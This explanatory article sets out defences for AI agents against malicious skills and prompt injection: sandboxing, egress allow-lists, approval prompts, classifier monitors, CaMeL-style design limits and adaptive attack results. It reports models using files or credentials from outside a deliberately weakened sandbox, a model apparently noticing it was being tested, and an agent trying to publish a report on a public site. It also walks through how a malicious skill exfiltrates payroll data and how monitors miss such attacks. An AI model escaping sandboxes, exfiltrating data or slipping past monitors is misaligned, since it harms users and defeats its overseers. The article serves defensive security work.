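The sandbox alone wouldn't stop the upload. The user has to put the spreadsheet inside it for the agent to work on, and if the sandbox has an open network connection, the skill can send the file out. The sandbox does prevent a skill from searching the rest of the disk, installing something permanent or moving on to other machines. Cutting off the network completely would block the upload, but many agents need some connection, if only to reach a model that runs on another company's servers.

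Sandboxing slows an agent only slightly. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when an agent opens a connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes about 20% to 40% longer, which hardly matters when the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Maintenance is the larger burden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

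A sandbox also has to withstand the model inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the roughly 1,800 tasks could not be completed without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

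These rates measure how often a model will use a gap in its sandbox instead of giving up on its task, not how often it would escape a properly built one. The newest model, Mythos 5.2, uses gaps far less often than earlier Claude models. Some of that improvement may not carry over to real work, though, because the model also suspected it was in a test more often than they did. At 3.1%, it still went outside the sandbox in more than 50 scenarios, so an owner shouldn't rely on a sandbox with known gaps.

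### Limits on outgoing connections

An owner can list the addresses that an agent may contact and block all others. At Maiti's company, the research agents may reach only Anthropic's model, the code-hosting site GitHub and a project tracker. The network enforces the list, so if one of these agents tried to send the staff file to the stranger's server, the network would refuse the connection and log the attempt.

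This is the first control that would reliably stop the upload once the user has installed the skill and the model is following it. It works only because the stranger's server isn't on the list of allowed destinations. If the list includes a popular file-sharing or code-hosting site, an attacker could open an account there and have the skill send the file to it instead.

The same leak can happen without an attacker. Anthropic describes an internal case where Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate check blocked the attempt. A list of approved addresses would have let the report through if it had included that site. Anthropic has since added a rule based on whether the specific destination is public or private, which is more precise than approving a whole site.

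Maiti mentions that large services often change the numerical addresses behind their names, so a list can stop working until someone updates it, and that developers keep needing temporary exceptions. An agent that browses the web for its user can't have a short list, but one that only summarises spreadsheets could have a list with a single entry, the model's address. That list would need very little upkeep, and few other controls would give the user as much protection for as little work.

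### Asking the user

The agent can also ask before it acts. In the example, it might ask the user for permission to upload the staff file to an unfamiliar address. A user who reads the request and refuses prevents the theft, but some users will assume that the upload is a normal part of the skill and approve it.

Claude Code users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to its August 2026 account. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are for harmless actions. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

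A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and at one point replaced the text of an approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow an action. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

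| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Adding the testers as a second layer would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

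The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier was better. But the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they tired, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking less often should help, but not enough, because testers missed about 83% even early on. People may also struggle to recognise a dangerous command. A plain-language message, such as "this will send your file to an address you have never used", might work better, though the experiment didn't test that.

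Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Some of those rejections must be about taste or efficiency instead of safety, but the rate suggests that people pay more attention to one question about the whole task than to fifty about its steps. A user would have a fair chance of noticing "upload the file to an outside server" in a plan.

Too many requests can also lead people to switch the control off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests disabled. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards this setting. Warnings from scanners probably have a similar effect when most flagged skills turn out to be harmless. An owner deciding whether to add a request or a warning should consider how much attention it will take from the existing ones.

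### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most of the approval requests. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so the text of a malicious skill can't influence it directly. In the example, the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send the file to an unknown server, a mismatch the classifier should catch.

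The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower review rechecks whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic's earlier account gives the error rates.

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Simulated data theft allowed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real overreach by the agent allowed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

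The review removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the missed thefts. That is a reasonable trade-off if it keeps people from turning the classifier off. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate based on about 9 misses out of 52, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a piece of work, and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the work's history. The spreadsheet skill might get through in the same way if the user said "summarise this and share it with the team".

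The classifier's miss rate varies with the difficulty of the test. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested it with simulated attacks, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Auto mode's main weakness is evidently ambiguous permission, which is common in real work.

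Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

The classifier's benefit is also hard to measure on a model that already resists prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. That left almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The extra layer clearly helped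 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a comparable automatic reviewer lowered the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

The clean result for Claude also has limits. The test covered only 72 different scenarios, so by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones. The attackers had also tuned their attacks to an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models tested.

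Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment, and the company still tells people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier adds a small delay and uses some extra computing power. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most active users adopted it first.

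### Logging

A log records what the agent did, including which file it sent, where and when. It can't stop the upload, which takes a second or two, but someone who reads the log can find out that it happened and perhaps prevent the next one.

The European Commission's experience shows how long detection can take even with a security team on duty. The attackers stole a key on 19 March and began exploring the account that day. The first alerts reached the team on 24 March, partly because of unusually heavy network traffic, and the Commission secured the stolen key on 25 March. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which a criminal group published on 28 March. Copying a single spreadsheet would create far too little traffic to trigger that kind of alert.

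Investigation still helped the Commission work out which key the attackers had used and which of its hosting customers (up to 71) to warn. There was no sign that the attackers had moved into other accounts. The user with the staff file would similarly want to know how many files the skill had uploaded.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them or a program raises alerts that people trust. They also need to go back far enough. Chu describes attacks in which a document alters an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated task. An owner who keeps logs for only a week would see the changed behaviour but not its cause. Chu also found no benchmark that tests such threats, so nobody can say how well current controls handle them.

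### Recovery

A backup can't help here, because the stranger already has a copy of the file. The user can remove the skill, change any passwords that were in the file, and warn the staff to watch their bank accounts, but the stranger will still know the salaries.

Recovery can also fail by leaving attackers a way back in. After the first break-in, the Trivy team replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. The maintainers think the attackers may have used a still-valid credential to obtain the new ones. The attackers came back on 19 March and again on 22 March, after the team had removed the first set of malicious releases.

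Revoking everything at once is safer but more disruptive, because anything that depends on the old credentials stops working until someone supplies new ones. The owner also has to know which credentials the agent could reach. This is hard when keys are scattered across start-up files and settings, as they were at Maiti's company before the redesign, and much easier when one program holds them all.

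## Limiting what an agent can do by design

Most of the controls that could protect the user of the spreadsheet skill work only some of the time. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, thinks adding more of them is the wrong response to an attacker who can keep trying. On this view, developers should build an agent so that text from strangers can't trigger a harmful action even when it misleads the model.

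In September 2025, *The Economist* argued that software built on language models needs the sort of redundancy Victorian engineers relied on when they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly agreed, but not about security, where "99% is a failing grade", because bad iron fails more or less at random while an attacker looks for the 1% of attacks that work. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison (2025) cites in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes defeated all 12 defences they faced.

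### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The third is usually the easiest to remove, but an agent can send data out in many ways, even just by loading an image or showing a link that the user clicks. One tool can supply all three abilities. An email account, for example, holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends mail.

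OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the third ability by limiting outgoing network requests. According to OpenAI, a prompt injection can still make ChatGPT's answers less accurate. Willison approves of the design because fixed rules set the limits, rather than another AI system that an attacker might mislead. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop someone determined to steal data. OpenAI's head of security says the mode isn't for everyone, since users lose some functions.

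Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than theft. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example is a bot that manages a user's email. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run it in a test environment with no real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (removing C).

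Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harms that the trifecta leaves out, such as deleting files. He later updated his post *New prompt injection papers* to object that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", when an agent with no private data can still do damage. Meta's example of a research assistant that fills in web forms could presumably submit an attacker's text to hundreds of sites. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to other security principles and still recommends defence in depth.

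### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe how to build such agents in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a separate paper from Snyk's study of skills. Their principle is that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each of their six patterns prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

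| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little through outside data |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that document misclassified |
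| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

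Suppose a user asks an agent that plans first to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the agent commits to a plan of two actions: reading today's entries and sending one email to John Doe's address. It then reads the calendar, where an outsider's invitation contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. Even if the model tries to follow that instruction, the software blocks it because forwarding the inbox isn't in the plan. The attacker can still change the text of the email to John Doe, because the model writes it after reading the invitation.

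Map-reduce suits a request such as "find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department". The agent gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no, then emails the files marked yes. A malicious file may contain instructions to search the disk for passwords, but the model reading it can't carry them out. At worst, the model mistakes the file for an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice.

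### CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, but it still leaves an agent open to some attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The model that reads the email can't send anything, but a malicious email can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planning model then sends the reminder to the attacker.

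Google DeepMind's CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, and nothing from the email, and writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model with no tools extracts the address. The privileged model never sees it.
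3. The software running the program labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it is as untrusted as the email.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients, a known address passes. For an unknown one, the software asks the user.

No language model takes part in the last step, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded, but the agent processed about 2.8 times as much text.

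### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that an agent takes only actions from a plan that depends solely on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL also requires every action to satisfy the policy. If the software enforces both correctly, no email or web page can add an action to the plan.

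Outside text can still influence which part of the plan the agent follows. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a false date can trigger the payment. An attacker can also do harm through an action that the plan and policy both allow, as with the altered email to John Doe.

The policy itself may be wrong. A rule that allows messages only within the company stops data from leaving, but a malicious email could still make the agent ask a colleague to approve a fraudulent payment. Users also have to write these rules and keep them current, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires this. A stricter policy requires users to approve more actions, which adds to approval fatigue.

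The guarantee also doesn't cover the text of an answer. If hidden text in a spreadsheet makes the quarantined model report the wrong total, the user gets a false summary even though the agent has done nothing forbidden. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from the guarantee. The developers also demonstrated two indirect ways for information to leak out of their system.

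These limits depend on correct labels, and CaMeL treats everything the user enters as trusted, including a paragraph pasted from an attacker's website.

### A malicious skill on the trusted side

Installing a skill has much the same effect as pasting in the attacker's paragraph. Suppose the user's agent runs on CaMeL and the spreadsheet skill is installed as trusted instructions. The planning model has to read the skill to follow it, so it writes a program that reads the staff file, summarises it and uploads it to the stranger's server. Because the upload is part of the plan, the agent sends the stranger everyone's salary without violating control-flow integrity.

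A policy might still block the upload, depending on what it checks. If the company has listed who may receive staff data, the upload fails because the stranger isn't on the list. If the policy only checks whether the address came from a trusted source, the upload goes ahead, because the address came from the skill.

If the software treated skills as untrusted, they couldn't tell the agent what to do, which is the reason for installing them. A more practical compromise would let a skill shape the plan within limits the user sets for the task. A skill for summarising spreadsheets, for example, could read one file but couldn't send anything.

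Peters-Gill and colleagues studied a similar failure in systems where one agent gives instructions to others. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. Malicious text in a database led the third agent to send the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The first two agents had handled the text as data, but it reached the third agent inside an instruction, so the third agent treated it as trusted.

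The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which preserves the labels. In a test with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. This works because the system has a record that the text came from a database. It wouldn't fix the spreadsheet skill, because there the user has told the system to trust the source.

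### Adaptive tests in 2026

Developers had tested most designs of this kind against fixed sets of attacks, and many detectors had scored well on such tests before adaptive attackers defeated them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent, a program outside the model that checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tried one type of adaptive attack on one small model, and they suspect that adapting the attack made it less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

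*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of ten defences on five models. The automated attacker had six rounds to improve, with only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini. The first three filter what the agent reads, while DRIFT restricts what the agent does but relies partly on a language model's judgement.

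| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten overall. Ma and colleagues explain that CaMeL tracks where information came from, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker, provided CaMeL's policies are correct.

Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The adaptive attack then succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. It succeeded at most 11% of the time on either kind of task against three designs that restrict the agent's actions, including Progent and DRIFT.

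A much simpler limit, checking a model's replies with ordinary program code, also held up. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets got past the code check in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, the leak rate for such attacks is probably below 0.02%. However, checking a reply for secrets is presumably easier than deciding whether an email should go out.

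*INFUSE* (2026) gives reason not to generalise from these results. It adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that work by typing commands, and neither adaptation measurably improved security. The result applies to those adaptations, not to the full CaMeL system. But many agents that use skills run commands, and a single command can do so many things that a useful policy is probably hard to write.

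### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL reduced task completion by 7 percentage points in its original test. Later tests have found larger reductions. In Ma and colleagues' study, it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Across five models, adding CaMeL to every agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points.

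The loss was smaller for stronger models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost 13.4 points on average, which implies about 27 points for the other three, all released in 2025. Newer models seem to have roughly halved the loss on the same tasks, probably because they write better plans. The original 7 points came from a different test with a single agent, so the higher figures mean that the first result was too optimistic for more complicated work, not that CaMeL has got worse.

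Better planning can't prevent all of the failures. Most occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data, and couldn't add a step when the data showed it was needed. If a user asks CaMeL to do everything on an online to-do list, the design is the obstacle, because the list is outside text and must not determine the agent's actions. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences.

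### Which layer should carry the guarantee

People can follow both approaches. A design limit is one more layer, and it acts at a different step from a scanner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxes and user confirmation as far as possible, whichever pattern an agent uses. People still disagree about whether a layer that usually works can ever be good enough to protect an agent with all three parts of the trifecta.

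In August 2026, after Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude in auto mode had all failed, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like this to be true but wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package if running it looked like a normal part of testing a project. The spreadsheet skill poses the same difficulty, because its instructions come from a source the agent has reason to trust.

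Fixed rules fail too. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had found a gap in the rule limiting which web addresses Claude could visit, and had extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Six months earlier, the security company PromptArmor had extracted files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, through an address on its approved list. But a developer who finds a gap in a rule can close it, as Anthropic did in the first case, whereas retraining a classifier may lower its miss rate without revealing which attacks it still misses.

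Even so, the case for relying on the model has become stronger. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 1.5% of the time with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had almost nothing left to prevent. Someone using such a model for work that is easy to undo could reasonably decide that CaMeL isn't worth the tasks it stops the agent from completing. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and a low success rate against those is not enough when one success would expose a company's payroll. It makes sense to use design limits to prevent the few harms that the owner can't accept, and to rely on the model and its classifiers for the rest.

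The owner of the spreadsheet agent can restrict its connections to the company's own account with the model's provider. This protects the staff file even after someone installs the malicious skill, because the restriction applies no matter who wrote the agent's instructions. The owner of an email assistant has to rely on a list of permitted recipients or on a person who reads each draft. If neither is practical, the owner can still keep the payroll out of the mailbox.
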